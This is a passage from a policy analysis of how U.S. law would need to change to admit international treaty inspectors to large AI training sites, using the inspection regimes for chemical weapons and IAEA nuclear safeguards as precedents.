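Congress could avoid this problem by giving the inspection agency permanent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws a capped amount from the Federal Reserve each year without a new vote, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. An AI statute could similarly let an agency keep the fees it charged large developers. The June draft would have given CAISI some power to charge fees. Congress can still reduce permanent funding, as it did in 2025 when it cut the consumer bureau's cap almost in half.

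### How departments divide chemical inspections

The State Department is the national authority for chemical inspections, but companies deal mainly with the Commerce Department. Executive Order 13128, which Clinton signed in June 1999, authorised Commerce to obtain and carry out inspection warrants. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security also collects the companies' declarations and leads the American team at private plants. The Defense Department handles visits to military sites.

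The U.S. Code requires a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to accompany each inspection team and bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from doing so. The number of American officials must be as small as possible, and those present must help the company deal with the inspectors.

These rules reflect two fears. A foreign inspector might be a spy, which is a reason to bring an FBI agent, and a domestic regulator might use the visit to look for unrelated violations. For AI inspections, Congress could address the second fear by excluding officials who enforce copyright, competition or employment law. Bringing an FBI agent would be more awkward, because a developer could cite the agent's presence as evidence that a supposedly routine visit was a criminal search. That objection succeeded in the Texas immigration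 case. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the agent to counterintelligence and barring any other use of what the agent saw.

The FBI rule also suits short visits better than permanent ones. In October 2000 Congress exempted the plants where the United States was destroying its chemical weapons. International inspectors were always present at those plants, so a strict reading of the original rule could have kept FBI agents there for years. The MIRI draft's resident inspectors would raise the same problem at every large training site.

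### A duty that came before its funding

In October 1998 Congress required the FBI to provide escorts, but it did not settle how to pay for them until November 1999. For two years, the State Department had to reimburse the FBI for its costs on request, up to a total of $2 million, according to notes to the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*. At least 180 days before that period ended, the FBI's director had to tell Congress how the bureau would fully fund the work afterwards.

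The sum was tiny by federal standards, and the departments had time to resolve the issue because industrial inspections started late. About six of the 24 months had passed before inspectors completed their first visit to a private plant. The departments would not have that time under an AI agreement if inspections began when it entered into force. The escort requirement would then be a legal obstacle as well as an expense, because an inspection without the required agent would break American law.

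Under this arrangement, one department's duty can also depend on another's budget. The same annual bill funds Commerce and the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A different bill funds the State Department. If Congress passed only the first, Commerce could have escorts ready for the inspectors while the national authority lacked the staff to approve the visit.

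### Dues abroad and hosting costs at home

An inspected country helps fund the body that employs the inspectors, and it also pays its own officials to receive them. The OPCW, the international chemical inspectorate, had a budget of roughly €80 million a year in the mid-2020s, about as much as the June draft would have authorised for CAISI alone. The United States owed about 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had a regular budget of more than €400 million, and the American share was about a quarter.

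The United States often pays its dues to international bodies late. Many of these bodies expect payment in January, but since the 1980s the United States has usually paid from the budget that begins the following October. In 2001 and 2002 the OPCW ran short of cash and cut back its inspections. Late payments by the United States and other members contributed to the shortage, although the organisation had also overestimated its income.

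Congress can stop payments altogether, sometimes through a law that has nothing to do with inspections. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011, two American statutes from the 1990s automatically cut off US funding. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget, and the United States lost its vote in the agency's General Conference two years later. If a UN inspecting body for AI admitted Palestine as a full member, the same statutes could cut off American dues unless Congress granted an exception. The body would be safer with a cash reserve and a rule that allowed inspections in a member state to continue while that state was behind on its dues.

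Hosting could cost more than the dues, especially with resident inspectors. Suppose an AI agreement covered 100 large sites and required one American official on duty at each, day and night. Filling one such post takes about five full-time employees, so the government would need 500. If each cost $200,000 a year, including benefits, travel and training, the total would be $100 million. That would take CAISI's entire authorised budget under the June draft, leaving nothing for testing models. Cameras and sensors could replace many of the night shifts, but the agency would still need technicians to maintain them and check for tampering.

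### What Congress has proposed for AI

The June draft remains the most complete plan for building a capable American agency, although it did not mention treaty inspections. Besides the money, it would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the government's standard pay scale, the General Schedule, whose maximum is just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI developers pay. The draft's section on international cooperation dealt with technical standards and excluded China from the proposed coalitions unless the US Trade Representative certified that it was complying with world trade rules.

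Congress was also considering a narrower bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law. Text from the House Science Committee (2026) gave the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre, and a later committee version allowed three months to appoint a director. The committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

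A month later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which replaced their June plan for frontier AI with a different office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single definition, which specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints this official. Other under secretaries in the department need Senate confirmation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office shows that none of the bill's nine sections sets up the office, gives it general funding, or grants it special hiring powers. The office could charge only limited fees.

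The Under Secretary would nevertheless have 180 days to invite public comment and complete three sets of regulations. The Commerce Department took fourteen months to publish its chemical inspection rules after Congress passed the 1998 act, even though it already had lawyers, staff and a budget. The new office might still open without funding, because the Secretary could lend it staff from elsewhere in the department. But that would leave other offices short-staffed, and few of the borrowed staff would know how to audit a training run.

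It is unclear whether Trahan's revision solves this problem. She released an outline on 19 November but had not published the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said the revised bill and two rivals would all place a new regulator in Commerce. It compares the regulators' powers, not their budgets. Even if the revision authorises a large sum, the regulator will still need a separate appropriation.

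One of the rivals, the SAFE AI Act, would put US government evaluators inside AI companies. They would already know the sites and staff, which would help if international inspectors later arrived. The bill would also require far more government employees than the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that mandatory review has force only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

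### Which agency could receive the inspectors?

The Bureau of Industry and Security has the most relevant legal experience. It has hosted international inspectors at private chemical plants since 2000, and it knows the advanced chip market from administering export controls. Developers might object that the bureau also investigates export violations and could use a treaty visit to look for them. Chemical companies face a similar problem, since the bureau controls chemical exports too, but the stakes would be higher for a company with billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Separate staff and limits on sharing information would reduce the conflict. The bureau's main weakness is technical, because export licensing does little to prepare its staff to check whether training code uses a forbidden technique.

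CAISI has more of the necessary expertise but much less experience of enforcement. Under the June draft, it would have written voluntary standards and evaluated models, work that depends partly on companies' cooperation. If its staff also helped force entry, developers might be less willing to share information with them. The centre is also small, and two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by late July 2026.

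The Department of Homeland Security is another candidate. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make it a regulator of advanced AI. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knows how to protect networks and handle classified information, but CISA too needs AI specialists. The BRIDGE AI Act would start a pilot programme to bring them in from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's funding for 2027 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

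Some of the people best prepared to host inspectors work in agencies poorly suited to the role. In June, Trump asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for assessing advanced models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The NSA has cleared staff with deep technical knowledge, but because it is an intelligence agency, its presence would make it harder to persuade China that American inspections were not a cover for espionage. Beijing could respond by having its own intelligence officers escort American inspectors.

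The Energy Department's national laboratories have staff with security clearances and experience running very large computers, but most of their scientists work for contractors. The chemical weapons statute lets contractors accompany inspectors at government facilities if a federal employee leads them, but it has no such provision for private sites. The June draft would also have required outside fellows doing AI work for an agency to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions. Laboratory experts could therefore advise on logs and code, but unless Congress changed the rule, a federal official would have to decide what the inspectors could see.

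The most workable arrangement would probably divide the job much as the chemical system does. The State Department would deal with the inspecting body, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would handle declarations, entry and warrants. CAISI would supply technical experts but take no part in enforcement. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency could train the escorts, since it inherited the work of the office that accompanied Soviet inspectors in Utah. One department would need clear authority to settle disputes between agencies, because such disputes helped delay the first chemical inspections.

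An agency would have to start recruiting inspectors well before the agreement entered into force. Security clearances can take many months, and specialists from AI developers may own shares in the companies they would inspect. Federal conflict-of-interest law would generally require them to sell most of those shares or stay out of inspections of those companies. If the agency waited for ratification before hiring, it would probably miss most of the MIRI draft's 120-day move into declared facilities.

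## Who controls a training site, and could they admit inspectors in time?

An agency with money, trained escorts and a signed warrant still has to find the person who can let inspectors in. At a chemical plant this is usually simple, because one company tends to own the land, the reactors and the records. At a large AI campus, ownership may be split among four or five companies, and the developer may own neither the building nor the chips.

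### The companies at Abilene

One of the largest AI campuses in the United States is in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land and leases part of it to Crusoe, which builds data centres, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). Crusoe built eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, as Crusoe (2025) announced. A single tenant has a long lease on all 32 data halls in the buildings, and JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025).

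The tenant is Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's trade directory entry *OpenAI*. OpenAI trains and runs its models through Oracle's cloud service, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Oracle also owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 they had the computing power of about 1,019,000 H100s. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, the whole campus working together would reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over sixteen minutes.

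Microsoft has taken over an expansion next to OpenAI's site in Abilene that OpenAI had turned down, O'Brien (2026) reported in March in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*. Crusoe is building the two new halls as well, and expects to switch on the first in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026). A request to inspect "the Abilene campus" would then cover two competing developers, and a warrant meant for only one of them would have to name individual buildings.

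The word "operator" is ambiguous here. Crusoe (2024) described the first two buildings as "designed, built, and operated by Crusoe". But Oracle operates the facilities as part of its cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Both descriptions may be right if Crusoe runs the power and cooling and Oracle runs the computers. A statute that imposed duties on "the operator" without defining the term would let each company claim that the other was responsible.

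The companies do not appear to have published the lease or the cloud contract, so we can only infer who controls what. Crusoe probably controls the outer doors and Oracle the data halls, though either might employ the guards at the gate. Oracle's staff would have to open the racks for a chip count, because Oracle owns the chips.

Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI probably each control some of the logs. Crusoe's building systems would record power and cooling, Oracle's cloud would record which machines were in use, and OpenAI's software would record what each job was doing. Compute accounting would need all three sets of logs. OpenAI presumably controls the model weights, even while they are stored on Oracle's machines. It may have encrypted them so that Oracle cannot read them, and its staff could delete the Abilene copy from an office in another state.

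### Whose consent counts

Under the chemical weapons statute, officials need no warrant if "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge" consents (govinfo, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). Read literally, "or" would let Lancium consent to a search of OpenAI's computers because it owns the land under them.

Courts would probably not accept that. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented out. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), it based a third party's power to consent on shared use and control of the property rather than legal ownership. On that reasoning, Crusoe could admit inspectors to the plant rooms it runs and Oracle could let them count its chips, but inspectors would need OpenAI's consent to examine its files. The Court has allowed searches by officers who reasonably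 but wrongly believed that the person consenting had authority. Officials who had read a declaration listing every company at the site would struggle to argue that such a mistake was reasonable.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for chemical plants, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the person who consents to an inspection vouches for their own authority to do so. If the plant has not consented within four hours of receiving the notice, the bureau seeks a warrant. Four hours may be enough for one company, but at a campus like Abilene a night manager would have to reach lawyers at three companies, and the landowner and lenders might also want to be consulted. An AI statute could require every declared site to name a representative who is on call day and night and authorised to answer for all the companies there.

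### Why a willing operator might ask for a warrant

An operator that voluntarily admitted a foreign inspection team could breach several contractual promises at once and lose a customer worth billions of dollars. Leases usually promise the tenant undisturbed use of the premises, and cloud contracts usually forbid the provider to disclose a customer's data. Large customers often also require background checks and approved visitor lists for entry to a hall. Loan agreements often treat a serious breach of the main lease as a default, which would give the lenders a reason to object as well.

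Such contracts commonly make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. A treaty that is not self-executing requires nothing of the operator, so the exception would not cover disclosures made under the treaty alone, but it would cover those made under a warrant. A careful operator might therefore withhold consent until a judge issued a warrant, then admit the inspectors immediately. Congress could avoid those hours of delay by providing that cooperating with an authorised inspection does not breach a contract.

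The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from handing over the contents of a customer's files without the customer's consent or a recognised legal exception. If the Act covers a training cluster, Oracle could not show inspectors OpenAI's training data on its own authority. An AI statute would need to state which records an inspection warrant covers and who must produce them.

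Stronger security rules could make it even harder to admit inspectors in time. An article in Lawfare proposed minimum standards for data centres that house sensitive AI projects, covering access, staff screening and the vetting of all incoming hardware. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they would also apply to inspectors and their measuring equipment, so the rules would have to let officials clear both in advance.

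### Export controls and classified work

Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese inspector might therefore need a licence where a French colleague did not. A conversation can count as a release, and so does letting someone look at equipment if that reveals controlled technology.

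Walking past closed racks and counting them would probably reveal nothing covered by export controls. Opening a server or reading its technical manuals might, and much of that information belongs to Nvidia or another supplier with no staff at the site. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. An export licence covering every approved inspector and every kind of information the agreement lets them see would avoid a new argument at each visit.

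The closest American model for a 24-hour deadline is eCFR's *Complementary Access* (2008), a set of rules for short-notice visits by the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. The rules require the company to tell the American escorts about any military technology at the location as soon as practicable after it learns of the visit. At a leased campus, the company running the building may not know what its tenant's customer is computing, so the developer would need the same duty.

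Classified work is harder to accommodate. A company's consent to one of these IAEA visits does not cover activities of direct national security significance, and the escorts may not let the agency have information about them. If a developer ran classified jobs in one hall, escorts could close that hall and offer other evidence about it, such as its power use. If the jobs moved around the whole cluster, the exclusion might cover the entire campus. A developer under suspicion would then have a strong reason to take on some defence work. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to keep classified jobs in separate, declared halls.

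The IAEA rules also let the bureau offer access to an adjacent location when it cannot provide the one requested. This could work for nuclear inspectors, who may be able to take environmental samples near a closed building. At Abilene the adjacent location might be Microsoft's, and inspectors who toured it would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's training runs.

### Visas and immunities

The inspectors also have to get into the country. *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, the online text of Article X from If Anyone Builds It, commits states to provide travel documents to whistleblowers but not to inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days after acknowledging a list of inspectors to issue them visas that allow repeated entries over at least two years. Without a similar rule, an AI inspector could spend the whole 24 hours waiting for a visa.

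Chemical weapons inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats, so the host state may not arrest or detain them, and their papers are protected. A 1945 US statute lets the president grant privileges to an international organisation by executive order. Clinton did this for the OPCW in June 1997, sixteen months before Congress passed the implementing act. An AI inspectorate's staff could therefore have immunity long before anyone had the power to let them into a private building.

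These protections can conflict with data-centre security. Guards may look for storage devices on everyone who leaves a hall, but searching an inspector without consent would violate the inspector's immunity. The chemical convention partly solves this problem by letting the host examine the team's equipment when it arrives in the country. An AI agreement could go further by requiring inspectors to accept screening at the door and use only devices that stay on site.

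### Settling the details in a facility agreement

Governments can resolve many of these questions before an inspection through a facility agreement, a document that sets out how inspections at one site will run. Under the chemical rules, the parties are the US government and the OPCW. The company does not sign, but it may help BIS prepare, observe the negotiations as far as practicable, and comment on the final draft.

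Whether a site needs an agreement depends on how dangerous its chemicals are. Every declared site that makes chemicals on the convention's first and most dangerous list must have one, and a new site must have it in place before production passes 100 grams. Plants handling chemicals on the second list get one unless the plant and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary. The American government seeks one for the remaining plants only if the company asks.

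An AI statute could copy the strictest of these rules and bar a new site from training above the reporting threshold until the government and the inspecting body had a facility agreement for it. For a campus like Abilene, the agreement could draw the site boundary around all the buildings that share a network. It could also record which company controls each door and each set of logs, where those logs are stored, and where the inspectors may work. The companies would need matching clauses in their leases and cloud contracts, because the facility agreement would not change those contracts.

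Keeping the agreement current would take effort, because a training site can change much faster than a chemical plant. Inspectors and escorts usually draft the agreement for a chemical plant during the first visit, and the plant may look much the same several years later. The Abilene site had two buildings in operation in December 2025 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, eight by November 2026.

A facility agreement also does not replace consent. Under the chemical rules, a company with an agreement may still refuse an inspection. An undeclared site facing a challenge inspection would have no agreement.

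### What inspectors would see

Once inspectors are inside, managed access determines how much they see. Under the IAEA rules, escorts may remove sensitive papers and cover equipment, as at chemical plants, and the American team leader decides whether each request fits the rules. Inspectors may see research data the company has already reported. They may see its other research data only if the leader hears from the company, consults the rest of the team and finds that access is both appropriate and necessary. This is more flexible than the exclusion in the chemical statute, which depends on what the convention requires. If the restrictions prevent the inspectors from achieving their aims, the escorts must make every reasonable effort to find another way to meet them.

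The chemical convention lets a host cover computers and log them off during a challenge inspection. This makes sense at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but in an AI inspection it would hide what the inspectors had come to check. An AI agreement could let escorts cover screens, labels and cables, but it would have to require them to keep the chips countable and the relevant logs available.

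Inspectors need not enter every hall. The chemical convention allows random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms themselves. If they picked eight of Abilene's 32 halls and the developer had added undeclared chips in four, they would have about a 70% chance of visiting at least one of those four. If the developer had altered only one hall, the chance would be 25%. Inspectors who suspected a small change would need to see more halls or make another visit.

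For logs, inspectors could instead write a search for a company employee to run. The result could show the chip-hours used by each job without revealing customers' names or any code. The employee might search a doctored copy of the logs, so inspectors would compare the result with the building's power records. Split ownership makes consent slower to obtain, but it also makes this deception harder, because a dishonest developer would have to get false records from the building's operator and the cloud provider as well.

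The IAEA rules protect inspectors' communications with their headquarters, including automatic transmissions from monitoring devices, but inspectors need their escorts' consent to remove or transmit documents, photographs and samples. A developer would be reluctant to let a sealed foreign device send data out of a building that held its model weights, so both sides would have to examine the device first and agree on how much it could transmit.

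### American companies' sites abroad

American companies run many data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56 per cent. These estimates are rough, because the researchers could not identify the operators of projects making up 36 per cent of the total value and had little information on China.

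Article X binds the host country, so the Emirati government would be responsible for a visit to an American-run campus in the United Arab Emirates. It would have to get the inspectors in under Emirati law, and an American warrant would have no force there. If the Emirates had not joined the agreement, inspectors would have no right to enter the country for this purpose, even if the company were willing to admit them.

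Foreign governments may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A host government could use such a power to make an operator cooperate with inspectors, but it could also use an inspection as an excuse to study an American developer's technology.

The United States would keep some influence through the company. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own nationals and companies abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Congress could therefore require an American operator to produce a foreign site's logs at an office in the United States. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement,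 the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The host country might forbid the company to send the logs, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's.

An AI agreement could reduce the conflict by making each government responsible for what it can enforce. The host country would have to admit the inspectors, and the operator's home country would have to make the company produce records.

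### A 24-hour demand, with only a treaty

A hypothetical campus in Texas has a landowner, a company that operates the building, a cloud provider that owns the chips and a developer that rents them. The campus is a declared site with as much computing power as Abilene. An employee tells the ISIA that the developer is carrying out a banned training run. The executive council approves a challenge inspection, and the ISIA calls the inspection at 9 a.m. on a Monday (hour 0).

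In this scenario, the inspectors are abroad and already have visas. They need an assumed 16 hours to reach Dallas and another three to drive to the site. The developer objects, and the operator will not admit anyone without a legal order. In the first version, the United States has ratified the treaty but Congress has passed no statute.

At hour 0, the State Department receives the demand. No law has made any office responsible for arranging the visit, so we assume officials spend two hours finding the right people at the companies. They then ask the operator to admit the inspectors.

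From hour 2 to hour 6 (the four hours are another assumption), the operator consults the cloud provider, which consults the developer. The operator then refuses to admit the inspectors, which breaks no American law.

At hour 6, the Justice Department looks for a court filing that would get the inspectors in. No statute authorises an administrative warrant, and no judge can issue a criminal search warrant because the banned run is not a federal crime. Government lawyers could ask a court to enforce the treaty directly, but the court would probably hold that Article X binds only the government. The legal process stops at this point, with 18 hours left.

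*Hours 6 to 24.* The president can telephone the chief executives, and federal agencies can hint that they will buy their AI elsewhere. This might work, particularly if the developer has done nothing wrong and wants to clear its name. Officials may watch the gate from a public road, but the treaty alone gives them no authority to search the cars that leave. The inspectors arrive at hour 19 and wait outside. At hour 24, the United States breaches the treaty. By then the campus could have performed about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP since the demand, almost 90 times the banned amount.

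### The same demand, with a statute

In the second version, Congress has passed an AI statute modelled on the 1998 Act, made the banned training run a crime and funded the escorts. The president does not use the national security veto. The most generous assumption is that investigators began checking the employee's account a week earlier, when the council first received it, and by Monday have enough evidence to show probable cause.

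The procedural limits below come from the rules for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*.

| Hour | What happens | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ISIA notifies the State Department, which is the national authority. | Start of the 24 hours in Article X |
| 1 | The State Department sends written notice, with the evidence, to the owner and the operator. | Assumption; the 1998 Act sets no fixed hour for challenge inspections |
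| 5 | The operator has not consented. The Justice Department applies for a criminal search warrant. | Four-hour limit in the BIS rules |
| 9 | A magistrate judge finds probable cause and signs the warrant. | Assumption |
| 13 | A court rejects the developer's emergency request to stop the search. | Assumption |
| 19 | The inspectors reach the gate with their Commerce Department escorts and an FBI agent. The operator reads the warrant and admits them. | Assumption, based on travel time |
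| 22 | The site's briefing on safety and layout ends, and the inspectors enter the first hall. | Three-hour maximum in the BIS rules |
| 24 | The inspectors are counting chips. | Article X deadline |

The United States has kept its promise with two hours to spare. But counting the chips cannot show whether the employee's allegation is true, because a banned run at a declared site would not change the number of chips. The inspectors need the job records, which the building's operator does not have. The cloud provider has some, and the developer keeps the rest on servers in California.

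In this version, the inspection therefore stalls when the inspectors need the logs. If the warrant does not cover the records in California, the Justice Department will probably need a second one from a court there. A chemical challenge inspection can last 84 hours, so if the second warrant took until hour 34, the inspectors would still have time to read the records, provided they still existed. The developer could have learned of the demand from the operator soon after hour 1. Deleting logs after that might count as impeding the inspection, which would be a crime, but a developer facing prosecution for the training run itself might take the risk. A statute that followed the 1998 Act closely would give nobody the power to pause the computers.

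The timetable also depends heavily on the week of preparation. If investigators had started at hour 0 and needed three days to corroborate the employee's account, the Justice Department would have applied for the warrant around hour 72, two days after the United States had broken the treaty. If the judge had found the evidence too weak, the legal process would have stopped at hour 9. The travel assumption matters less for a country with many large sites, because the inspecting body could keep a team there permanently.

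The missing logs are the easier problem to fix in advance. If a facility agreement listed where each company stored its records, prosecutors could prepare both applications before hour 5 and file them in the two courts at the same time. While the inspectors travelled, a duty to preserve records from the moment of notice would protect the evidence, and court orders would pause a suspected run.

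## What happened when nuclear inspections met national law?

The Texas timetable is hypothetical, but nuclear inspectors have worked for decades under national laws that raise the same problems. The United States took more than ten years to prepare for one inspection agreement and let it enter into force only when its own rules were nearly ready. Iran's parliament passed laws that took away access inspectors already had.

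### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept checks by the IAEA, called safeguards. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, as the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains. The state declares its material, and inspectors audit the records, measure the material and install seals and cameras. During a routine inspection, they may visit only the "strategic points" through which the IAEA expects material to flow.

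The limits of this system became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned that Iraq had been working secretly towards nuclear weapons, partly in buildings close to those inspectors had been visiting. A State Department official told senators at a hearing that the inspectors had no right to enter these buildings because Iraq had not declared them (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004).

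The basic agreement does provide for special inspections, which resemble challenge inspections. The IAEA can ask for one when the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job. But inspectors need the state's agreement to go beyond the usual places. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can demand urgent action, but it cannot force entry. In 1993 the agency asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced within weeks that it would leave the NPT. The agency has hardly used the procedure since.

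In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the factories that make certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, and sometimes undeclared ones, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site, two hours' notice is enough for any other building there. The agency is not allowed to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At many locations it needs a specific question or inconsistency to justify a visit, and it must normally let the state explain first. The NPT does not require a state to accept a Protocol, but 135 states without nuclear weapons had ratified one by May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report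 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

### Ten years to prepare one country

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, to accept safeguards. Other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their companies and expose their secrets while American competitors were exempt. President Lyndon Johnson therefore promised in 1967 to open American civil nuclear plants to inspection. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the United States gave the IAEA a list of facilities to choose from. The list grew to more than 250 facilities, of which inspectors had visited 18 by 2004.

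The United States made a similar offer when governments negotiated the Additional Protocol. It signed its own version on 12 June 1998, and President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002. The Senate consented on 31 March 2004, the date of Lugar's floor statement (*US Senate ratifies the Additional Protocol*, 2004). Congress did not enact the implementing statute, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, until 18 December 2006. Bush signed the instrument of ratification on 30 December 2008 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Ratifies the IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2009). The Protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, when the American ambassador handed the notification to the agency's director (IAEA, *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*).

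Part of the delay was deliberate. Ambassador Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators in 2004 that the government controlled when the Protocol would enter into force and would wait until the country could meet its obligations. A Commerce Department official promised that companies would see the final regulations before then. The chemical weapons convention had entered into force before the United States had a law to implement it, but under the Protocol the United States never owed the IAEA a visit that American law did not allow.

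Law-making accounts for only part of the ten and a half years, since almost four had passed before the Senate received the Protocol. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, suggest that ratification may have been late because research sites, especially the national laboratories, had to be prepared for visits.

The delay in the American Protocol did little harm, because nobody expected inspectors to uncover a secret weapons programme in a country that openly had nuclear weapons. Other countries also went ahead, and 88 had Protocols by the time the American one took effect. Such a delay would be unacceptable in an AI agreement, because the United States would be one of the two countries that most needed to be restrained.

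The order of the steps is still worth copying. The Senate could forbid the president to ratify an AI agreement until Congress had passed a complete statute and the responsible agency had its rules ready. In 2004 it set a milder condition, requiring the president to certify before ratifying that regulations on protecting national security information would be in force within 180 days, according to the resolution text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Protocol also gives a state 180 days after entry into force to send its first main declarations. For AI, these periods would have to be much shorter, and chips could be moved during them unless a temporary freeze applied.

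### What the United States kept off limits

The United States accepted every article of the model Protocol but added a right to keep inspectors away from "activities with direct national security significance". This national security exclusion also lets the government leave such activities out of its declarations. The government alone decides when to use the exclusion and does not have to explain its decision to the IAEA. In 2002 the American ambassador to the agency wrote that his government would make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and a related right to manage access. The Defense Department did not expect to declare any site it owned or ran.

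The exclusion resembles the president's veto in the chemical weapons statute but has a much stronger legal basis. The IAEA's board approved a text that contained the exclusion, so a president who uses it does not breach the agreement. Brooks tried to reassure senators that officials would not apply it too broadly, saying it was "not a national inconvenience exemption", but nobody outside the American government can check whether they do.

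This exclusion is tolerable in nuclear inspections because, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed out, the agency already knew the United States had undeclared nuclear activities, so there was little for inspectors to discover. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, however, each would want to know about the other's undeclared activities. If either could exclude any data centre without explanation, it could hide a banned training run in one. A narrower exclusion could let a government hide what a military cluster was computing, but still require it to declare the chips and prove by some agreed method that they had not been used to train a large model.

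China and Russia kept even more off limits. Uribe and colleagues found that both had removed all the articles on complementary access from their Protocols. The two countries mainly report nuclear exports and other dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. China's Protocol therefore provides no precedent for the short-notice visits on Chinese territory that an AI agreement would need. Britain and France kept complementary access but narrowed what they report.

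### Consent and warrants in the nuclear statute

In the U.S. Code, the 2006 statute closely follows the chemical weapons statute in its rules on written notice, consent, research data and which regulators must stay away from private sites.

Nuclear and chemical inspections have different warrant rules, and the difference could help AI inspectors. The chemical statute requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection, but *Title 22* of the U.S. Code lets a judge issue an administrative warrant for a nuclear visit based on suspicion. Officials need probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of the error or omission. They can also get a warrant without suspicion if they chose the location under a neutral plan.

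If Congress copied this rule, officials who suspected that a data centre had more chips than its operator had declared could ask for an administrative warrant. They would still need evidence, so the deadline problem would remain. An operator could also argue, as in the Texas immigration case, that officials were really looking for a crime. But a wrong declaration may be an innocent mistake, so the rule would suit it better than a procedure designed for prosecutions.

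A second provision lets officials enter with neither consent nor a warrant when the Protocol requires access within two hours or less, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress cannot authorize searches that the Amendment forbids, so the provision mainly removes a statutory obstacle. It would help in a closely regulated industry, which frontier AI probably is not yet.

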